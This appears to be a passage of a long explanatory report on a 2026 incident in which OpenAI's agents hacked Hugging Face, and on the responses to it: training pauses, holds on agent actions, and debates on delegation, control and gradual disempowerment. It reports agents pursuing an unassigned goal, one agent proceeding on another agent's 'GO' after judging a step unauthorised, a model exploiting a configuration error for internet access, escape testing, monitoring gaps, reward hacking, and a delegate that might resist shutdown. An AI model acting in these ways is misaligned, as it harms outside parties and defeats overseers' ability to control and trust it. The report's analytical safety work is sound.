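About 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or nearly ten a minute. At one minute each, one person would need about 146 eight-hour days, or seven months of full-time work, to read them. It would probably take longer, because METR found many messages hard to interpret without a lot of context.

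Besides the messages, METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, which made up most of the record. Many were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person would need about 34 working years to read them all.

METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than three people could check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described an attacking agent's deception without making clear that it was deceptive. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also joined the attack, and METR could not rule out that its AI analysts sometimes lied. A team leader who relies on a morning digest also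 depends on summaries they can't fully check, but few would choose a summariser that had taken part in the misconduct. METR used one because it considers a similar investigation by people alone infeasible in the time available.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two public reports, a 37-page one from OpenAI and a 91-page one from METR and Redwood. METR and Redwood focused on 7 to 13 July. They didn't examine the missed warnings in May or the agents' later activity inside OpenAI, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those events.

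### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Both companies have since held back some of their training. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks.

| Company | What it stopped | Dates in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Restarted |
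| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October | Restarted, without internet access |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January at the earliest | Still on hold |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired before restarting. People could do this within 11 days partly because fast AI systems did the searching. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, one of which could have let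 hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI also now tells on-call staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At July's average rate, the agents would have posted about 280 messages in that time, of which a person could have read perhaps 30. The rule works anyway, because staff don't have to understand the messages to stop the agents. Unlike a warship's crew, a company that stops a test unnecessarily risks only some time and computing. OpenAI eventually wants software to shut down the worst cases automatically.

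*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. The delay was not a response to an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic says it will wait longer if safety work hasn't advanced enough by January.

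Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original November date, so nobody can confirm that anything moved. The author accepts that something probably moved, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The post also notes that Anthropic released new models in September and November, so customers saw no slowdown. Anthropic has begun to let some evaluators work inside the company, and they could in principle confirm the dates.

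### The case for slowing development

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown a group of agents pursuing a goal that nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed building AI slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting it. He called this "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of a public letter that his essay links to.

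Amodei thinks that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models do show such behaviour, he argues, so even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. This makes the value of a pause depend on what people do during it. He proposed three steps:

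- independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to at once;
- common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they will cooperate.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed the idea, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would not have prevented the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release.

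At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law that would, among other things, limit how far AI can improve itself without people. UA.News reports that the law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone used a markedly stronger model to improve its successors, and that a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted its own 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work.

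Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing a different kind of limit, a ceiling on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may be. A company could raise the ceiling after proving that its safeguards worked at the current level, starting with people's ability to see and understand what the model is doing. But the ceiling would not limit speed, which was Wiener's concern.

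### Those who reject slowing down

President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a slowdown that rivals share and can verify. No such agreement exists. Amodei, who shares part of Trump's worry, insists that China must not overtake the United States during a slowdown and wants to restrict its access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. His condition might therefore make a slowdown acceptable to the US government, but it also makes it harder for China to agree.

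Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His example suggests that each company can hold back a risky model when it has to. That may work when a company has noticed the danger, but OpenAI had not recognised the danger in July.

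Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposes a slowdown, which would reduce his company's sales. Slowing has commercial costs for others too. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports unease among startups that buy from the two firms. Other critics accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors. They may be right about its motives, but the rules might still make AI safer.

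### Making a running system wait

A training pause delays future models but doesn't slow down the ones already running. If a pause moves an agent's release from January to March, the agent will still act in seconds when it reaches customers. The delay helps them only if the agent's developer spends the two months on better monitoring and firmer limits. A hold on a particular action gives a person time to consider it, but doesn't delay future models.

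A hold is a delay between when a system is ready to act and when the act takes effect, during which a person can cancel it. Holds are worth having for acts that nobody can undo, such as sending money to a stranger or publishing private records. With some holds, the act goes ahead unless someone objects, as when a payment goes out after 24 hours. Others require a person's consent, as with the approval prompts that coding agents send.

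A timed hold takes less attention than requiring consent, but a 24-hour hold on the agents in July might only have delayed the attack by a day, because OpenAI's security alert didn't come until 19 July. Requiring consent would have been safer.

In one exchange in July, an agent put its work on hold because it judged the next step unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. The bank or server that carries out an action therefore has to enforce the hold itself, as a payment card enforces a spending limit, and check that a person ended it.

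Holds can cost a lot of time when one act depends on another:

total time = working time + number of holds in a row × length of each hold

Suppose an agent needs ten minutes to do the paperwork for a small firm's move to new offices. The job includes five contracts that the agent's owner must approve, and each depends on the one before. If she answers once every eight hours, the job takes 40 hours and ten minutes. An agent ten times faster would save nine minutes. Drafting all five contracts and asking her to approve them together would cut the job to about eight hours. That isn't always possible. For example, a landlord may want a signature before he discusses the parking spaces.

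Waiting can also do harm. If Hugging Face had needed to wait overnight before shutting out the agents, the agents would have had another night inside its systems. But cutting off access is easy to reverse, so a security system can do it immediately and ask for approval before deleting anything.

### Competitors that don't wait

A hold costs a company more when a rival does without one. In an invented example, two companies use agents to lease shops, and each landlord takes the first binding offer. A sound lease is worth $10,000 to either company, but 2% of leases have a flaw that costs the tenant $200,000. A person who reads the lease the next morning will spot any flaw and refuse to sign. The table shows a company's average earnings per shop that comes on the market, assuming equally fast companies each win half the shops.

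| | The rival waits | The rival signs at once |
|---|---|---|
| The company waits | $4,900 | $0 |
| The company signs at once | $5,800 | $2,900 |

The company earns more by signing at once, whatever its rival does. But if both sign at once, each earns $2,000 less per shop than if both had waited. If 5% of leases were flawed, signing at once would lose money, so both companies would wait even without a rule. The pressure to drop holds is therefore strongest where disasters are rare, or where someone else bears the damage, as Hugging Face did in part from OpenAI's test.

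AI companies face a similar choice over their models. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, and it warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. OpenAI says that without common rules, careful companies will lose to careless ones. Two weeks may also be too short to learn much. METR's visits to OpenAI to look into a single incident were spread over 18 days.

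A private agreement to wait could break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei wants a statute partly for this reason, but legislators are slow. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

Holds on everyday transactions may not need a new law. If a land registry refused to record any lease until the morning after the offer, neither company in the example could gain by signing at night. Banks could also hold payments until the next morning, although customers in a hurry might move to a bank that didn't.

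## Whether people with good AI delegates would keep their influence

If nobody agrees to wait, people who want to keep up have to rely on delegates. If everyone had an AI delegate that was as capable as any other system and sincerely tried to do what its owner wanted, people might keep their influence over the future, however slowly they thought. They might also lose it even if their delegates obeyed every instruction.

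### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a world in which people control 99% of the resources, while unaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, control the other 1%. The assumption is that for any plan an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources could use a matching plan to gain about as much. If so, people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

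Christiano credits the argument, which rests on symmetry, to another researcher, Jessica Taylor. It divides the people into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and delegates as good as the unaligned AI, which holds the remaining 1%. These 100 players have equal resources and skill, and differ only in what they will eventually do with their winnings. Each can therefore expect about 1% of the total, so the human groups together can expect about 99%. The human groups could do better by cooperating, for instance to shut down the unaligned AI.

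The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a plan that always wins. If such a plan existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it herself. The stealing is hypothetical in Christiano's version too. He explained in the comments that a delegate would find its own plan by the same method as the unaligned AI, because watching and copying that AI would leave the delegate a step behind.

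The argument appeals to slow people because it doesn't depend on how fast they think. If the delegate and its rival both think 1,000 times faster than the owner, her slowness doesn't put her at a disadvantage unless the delegate has to stop and ask her. If it does, the delay can compound. Suppose the unaligned AI's holdings grow 10% faster per year than people's because people's delegates wait for approvals. Its share would rise from 1% to half in about 48 years. If the same gap opened every month, as it might in an economy as fast as the one Hanson forecasts, it would take four years.

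### Why influence has to stay flexible

Most people haven't decided what they want for the distant future, such as how much wilderness to keep or whether anyone should settle other planets. Christiano's assumption is therefore about flexible influence, meaning resources or power that the holder can decide later how to use.

Suppose an unaligned AI wants to fill a valley with computers, and the nearby town hasn't decided between a forest and farms. If the best way to get computers into the valley is to buy land and save money first, the town can do the same and decide later. But if sellers give a discount to buyers who commit to one use for 99 years, the AI loses nothing by taking the discount, whereas the town could get it only by choosing before it was ready.

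Even people who keep their flexible influence might use it badly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the post with Christiano, argued that people's true preferences may give the long term far more weight than people do now. Christiano shared this worry, and was particularly concerned that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

### Where the symmetry breaks

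Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Lukas Finnveden, commenting on Christiano's post, sorted most of them into three groups.

It is easier to train an AI system, or set up an institution, to pursue a goal whose success is easy to check. A system that maximises profit gets a clear score every day, unlike one meant to help a town flourish. Allies also find it easier to coordinate around a simple goal. Some human values require living people to work out how to use resources, so an opponent can defeat those values by killing the people.

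Taylor's argument also assumes that one player's gain is another's loss, which isn't always true of real conflicts. A player can threaten to destroy things that everyone values. Small players also have less reason to avoid shared disasters. For example, a gamble might have a 1% chance of destroying everything and a 99% chance of winning the player another 0.5% of the world's resources. A player with 1% of the resources would have 1.49% on average after taking it, while a player with 99% would fall to 98.5%, so only the small player gains by gambling. Dai added that some people may actively want everyone dead, for instance to end suffering, and Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

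The remaining failures occur because people want more than influence. They want to stay alive and stay in touch with the world without going insane, which could be difficult among highly persuasive AI systems. They also spend money on dinners and holidays, while an unaligned AI could invest everything.

Few people would call the assumption literally true after reading this list. Dai suggested treating it as a goal to work towards, and Christiano said he would welcome a better name for the project of making it true. As a goal, it identifies the disadvantages that people would need to remove. With 99% of the resources, they could tolerate a small disadvantage for a while, but the example of the 10% gap shows they could not ignore it for long.

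### Short-term wishes and long-term competition

Dai's main objection is that there is a basic tension between respecting what users want now and competing successfully in the long run. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off, and Christiano has proposed delegates that serve a user's short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control. But users make mistakes, and a delegate that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than a system that plans decades ahead. Rival AI systems could also exploit the mistakes.

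Suppose the owner of the three restaurants tells her delegate to open a fourth. The delegate can see that a rival's AI is buying up the city's cold-storage warehouses and will soon be able to set the prices she pays for food. If the delegate opens the restaurant as she asked, she will lose the business.

Christiano replied that he had broader wishes in mind, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which would cover buying a warehouse. Dai objected that this was much broader than the preferences Christiano had described elsewhere, such as arranging a meeting for Tuesday. Christiano appeared to be using the narrow meaning to argue that the delegate was safe and the broad one to argue that it was competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were a stage in training, and that the finished delegate would learn from an even more capable AI that could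 identify which resources were worth having.

He also explained that he meant the preferences a user would have on reflection. A user may not be able to tell whether she is in control, he wrote, so her wish to stay in control can't be defined by what she currently believes control to be. Following those reflective preferences makes the delegate competitive, but it weakens the second test of agency, because the restaurant owner now depends on her delegate to judge whether she is still in charge and can't check its answer.

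Dai pointed out that such a delegate might resist being switched off if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that, for robustness, people may want delegates that always accept correction, even when their users would on reflection want something else. Delegates that followed this rule would still pass the third test, but an owner could sometimes stop a delegate that was right.

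### When to hand over a decision

Christiano compares whole populations over the long run. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when one person should delegate if she is unsure what the delegate believes and wants. That depends on how accurate the delegate's beliefs are, how closely its aims match hers, and its reach (the range of problems it can handle).

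Someone who would let a delegate decide anything at all needs what the researchers call total trust. In symbols, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_principal[ X | E_delegate(X) ≥ t ] ≥ t

This means that whenever she learns that the delegate expects at least $1,000 from a lease, she must expect at least $1,000 too, and the same must hold for every other quantity and amount. If the delegate may also have different aims, she must agree with all its preferences among possible acts once she knows its beliefs and goals, which few people could truthfully say even of their spouse.

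Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. In one example, a box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal chances. Alice would lose $12.50 on average by opening it, so she leaves it shut. Bob can find out one amount that is not in the box, but he judges payoffs by their square roots, so a $400 loss matters only twice as much to him as a $100 gain. He therefore opens some boxes that Alice, with the same information, would leave shut. Letting him decide still earns her $23 a box on average, compared with $29 if he shared her aims and nothing if she decided without his information.

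But whether Alice should delegate to Bob depends on his fee. In Herrmann and colleagues' example, he charges her $50 for each box he opens. They still recommend delegating, although she would lose about $2 a box in money. Bob does better on their score because it also counts every good box that Alice leaves shut as a loss to her. By the ordinary standard of average earnings, she should hire him only if he charges less than about $46.

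A delegate can also be worthwhile because it has access to more options. In another example, Alice can choose among three kinds of box and earns about $0.67 on average. Bob has the same beliefs and aims but can also choose two better kinds, so he earns $1.90. A fast delegate has this advantage wherever offers expire before a person can read them. But access to more options can also expose the delegate to worse problems, such as a manipulative seller who would never have bothered with Alice.

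### A thousand decisions a day

A simple calculation shows how much a delegate's reach can be worth. Suppose 1,000 decisions come up each day. A person has time for 50 of them and gets 98% right. Her delegate handles all 1,000 and gets 95% right. Decisions that nobody handles bring in nothing. Her daily results would be:

- doing it herself: 49 × gain − 1 × cost
- delegating: 950 × gain − 50 × cost

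Delegating adds 901 right decisions and 49 errors, so it makes more money only if an error costs less than about 18 times what a right decision earns (901 ÷ 49 ≈ 18.4). If a right decision earns $10, the threshold is about $184. At $100 an error, she makes $390 a day by herself and $4,500 through the delegate. At $300 an error, she makes $190 by herself and loses $5,500 through the delegate.

Making a delegate faster increases the gains from a good one and the losses from a bad one, but it hardly changes the limit. With 10,000 decisions a day at the same accuracy, the limit rises only from 18.4 to 18.9. But if the delegate's accuracy on 1,000 decisions rises from 95% to 99%, the limit rises to about 105.

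She can also divide the work with the delegate. Suppose an error costs $300 in 50 of the decisions and $20 in the rest. She would make $7,800 by leaving everything to the delegate and $8,265 by making the 50 risky decisions herself. This works only if somebody can tell in advance which decisions are risky.

So far the errors have been separate, about 50 on any given day. At $100 an error, most days bring in between $3,000 and $6,000. Now suppose the delegate makes no errors on 19 days out of 20, but on the other a single misunderstanding spoils all 1,000 decisions. Its accuracy is still 95% and the average is still $4,500 a day, but the bad day costs $100,000. A business with $50,000 in the bank would have more than a one-in-five chance of going bankrupt in its first five days. Checking a random sample of decisions on the good days would give no warning, because those days contain no errors.

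Errors can also do more harm when they happen together than when they are spread out. For example, 50 late payments in one day might make suppliers refuse credit. If the 50 errors do twice as much harm together as they would separately, the threshold falls from 18 to about 9.

The symmetry argument has the same weakness. Its 99 groups have 99 separate chances against the unaligned AI only if their delegates fail independently. If they all run copies of one model, any flaw an opponent finds in one delegate is in all of them. People who want 99% of the influence therefore have a reason to use different models, even if some are slightly worse.

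### The clever slave

These calculations count right and wrong decisions, but people can also lose their agency to a delegate that makes few mistakes. In 1960, Wiener saw this as an old problem of slavery. A master wants a slave to be intelligent, so that he can help, and also obedient, but Wiener thought a slave could not be completely both. He remarked that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled what their less intelligent Roman masters did, rather than obeying them.

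Unlike Wiener's slave, an AI delegate might have no purposes of its own, but it can still direct its owner by preparing her choices. Suppose 200 suppliers could provide the restaurant owner's vegetables, and her delegate cuts the list to three, from which she picks one. Picking one supplier from 200 takes about 7.6 bits of information and picking one from three takes about 1.6, so the delegate has done nearly four-fifths of the choosing. If she nearly always takes its first suggestion, the delegate has done almost all of the choosing. She never gets a supplier she doesn't want, even though most of what she wants now starts as the delegate's suggestion.

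She could keep more of the choice by setting the rules for the shortlist, but she would need to know something about vegetables to do that well. In a recorded talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano warned that this knowledge may disappear too. Someone who puts an AI system to work now often has to understand it quite well, but that person's job is itself likely to be automated. He expected fast, numerous AI systems with deep expertise to make the world hard for people to understand.

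### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from one owner to whole societies. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power, as businesses, governments and cultural institutions replace people with cheaper and better AI.

They distinguish two ways people keep these institutions serving human interests. One is explicit, through acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit and works because institutions can't function without people. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and reasonably content, whatever its leaders think of them. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work, wages and the spending they pay for could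 shrink, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

Competition would speed this up, because companies that insist on close human oversight would lose to those that hand over more decisions. Young people would stop training for work that AI is about to take over, which would make it harder to do without AI. AI companies could also use their new wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

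Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich in absolute terms while their share of decisions shrinks, much as Hanson's human investors do. In a harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until ordinary people can't afford necessities. The researchers say making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

Kulveit and colleagues undermine a premise of Christiano's argument. He starts with people holding 99% of resources, while they ask what keeps replenishing that share. Someone who owns nothing and lives on wages has resources only as long as employers need her work. If they stop needing it, even a perfectly loyal delegate has nothing to bargain with. States could give everyone shares in AI companies or tax AI profits and distribute the money, but people would need to secure this while their votes and work still gave them influence.

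### Delegates for everyone

Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully. But in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit says he expects these delegates to help without solving the problem, because companies and states would have delegates too and could pay for stronger ones. In Anthropic's market experiment, the people who happened to get the stronger model got better prices on average. Today companies rely on human thinking, so a clever person can sometimes outwit them. Kulveit expects that a person with a cheap model would usually lose to a company with an expensive one.

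Companies may also gain more than individuals from moving their thinking onto computers. Human brains already suit individuals well, but a company's employees misunderstand each other and lose information. Kulveit would bet that "it is easier to upload Google, than to upload you". A company's AI systems could also share all their information and act together, while millions of personal delegates would work for owners who disagree with each other. He concludes that people also need institutions, something like a state whose purpose is to strengthen its citizens.

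One reader of the post proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful delegate and have these delegates debate in a giant parliament. This would remove the inequality, but whoever ran the system would have enormous power over it. Another reader thought that delegates with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators, which would reduce the companies' advantage. Someone also asked why companies would act in ways that were catastrophic for their own shareholders. That is a fair question, since most shareholders are people or act for them, but shareholders' interests would do little to protect people who own no shares.

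*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a longer reply, rates such outcomes as ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Its author also rejects the premise that handing decisions to AI is bad, arguing that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI that decided better could give them more effective control over what happens to them. On this view, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. The author further asks whether people couldn't deal with the problems of disempowerment as they emerge.

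If AI does make better decisions, people may get more of what they want by handing decisions over to it, just as a patient gets more of what she wants from a good surgeon. But a patient who is unhappy with her surgeon can usually find another. Kulveit and colleagues worry that once people matter less to the institutions around them, they may no longer be able to take the decisions back. It is also unclear whether people could respond in time, because a change that is gradual for digital minds could be fast for people. If digital minds think 1,000 times faster than people, a change that takes 30 years of their own time takes 11 calendar days.

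*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, predicts that people will probably compete with skilled AI users before they compete with AI systems working alone. If so, people with good AI delegates may at first gain influence at the expense of people without them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) starts from the things people want to keep control of. They might keep that control without directly controlling AI systems. For example, residents who care about their swimming pool don't need to understand the software that runs the council's budget, as long as nobody can close the pool without asking them. Control over specific things is easier to protect than influence over everything, but someone has to list those things, and people often notice that something belongs on the list only after they have lost it.

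### AI systems that supervise delegates

In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Jaan Tallinn and Richard Ngo propose a kind of AI between a tool and a fully independent agent. Their delegate would understand requests in ordinary language and act on them without step-by-step instructions, but would have no lasting goals beyond the tasks its user had given it. It would never do something its user had explicitly told it not to do, but it could refuse requests, such as illegal ones.

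Unlike Wiener's slave, such a delegate has no plans for its master. Tallinn and Ngo accept that it won't do useful things nobody asked for or stop its user from making a series of bad choices. This is the weakness Dai pointed to, so their delegate would probably lose to an unrestricted rival in open competition. They hope people can avoid a race to fully independent AI.

Users would supervise these delegates by reporting mistakes, and developers would use the reports in further training. Tallinn and Ngo don't expect this to be enough in the long run, because AI systems will make decisions too fast and produce too much data for people to judge. The systems may also learn to appear to do well without actually doing so. In one experiment, people rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw. The AI learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that the claw only appeared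 to be holding the ball.

They therefore suggest using AI to supervise AI. A model can learn to imitate people's judgments and apply them to millions of actions, but it needs fresh human judgments. When people stopped supplying them in one set of experiments, the AI systems it supervised eventually found bad behaviour that the model still scored highly. Another method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions and a person decides which is more convincing. The judge has to read only the debate. Reading 1,200 words might take five minutes, so one person could settle almost a hundred disputes in a working day. Debate works only if exposing a lie is easier than making it convincing, which remains uncertain.

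Adding more supervisors helps little if they share a flaw. Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of dangerous commands. Two such checks that failed independently would together miss about 12 in 1,000 dangerous commands, but two copies of the same check would miss 110. The supervisors would also need supervising, so at the end of the chain somebody has to trust a system that nobody has fully checked.

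Tallinn and Ngo see more room for cooperation on safety than on capability, because everyone suffers if AI systems escape control. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, could share the small fraction of their data that covers crashes and moments when a driver had to take over. That would help rivals avoid accidents without giving away much else.

### Conditions for deferring to AI

People might eventually let AI systems make nearly all decisions about AI, including how to build safer successors. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how to do this if there is little time. Its author thinks a rushed handover carries huge risks and would much prefer to gain more time first, but expects that keeping people in charge of such decisions will become uncompetitive.

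For people to keep their influence, their AI delegates must not be secretly working against them. The delegates must also be wise and competent at tasks whose results people can't readily check, such as judging whether a safety plan will work. And some group of people, or an institution that people ultimately run, must still be able to correct them.

The systems needn't be perfect at the start. The author hopes that a good enough first generation would make the next one more trustworthy, and so on. He calls the range of good enough starting points the "Basin of Good Deference" and is fairly confident that something like it exists, though nobody knows how hard it is to reach. If the first generation falls outside it, each generation could make the next one worse.

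To make a good start more likely, Redwood Research suggests handing over to the least capable systems that can do the job, roughly at the level of top human experts, because more capable ones would be harder to check and better at deception. These systems might still run more than 30 times faster than people. If they get a good start, the author's personal guess is that they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rivals. At 30 times human speed, each system could do two and a half years of human thinking in that month.

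People could hand over tasks to AI gradually, starting with those where it has proved reliable and keeping others, such as strategy, until later systems could take them on. In the long run, they would still make the choices that depend most on values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space.

Those choices suit slow people because almost nothing is lost if people take ten years to make them. An AI running 30 times faster would experience the wait as 300 years, but it could do other work in the meantime. That other work might settle the question before people answered it. If AI systems covered half the deserts with solar panels and data centres while people debated how much wilderness to keep, people would still have the final say, but only over the remaining half.
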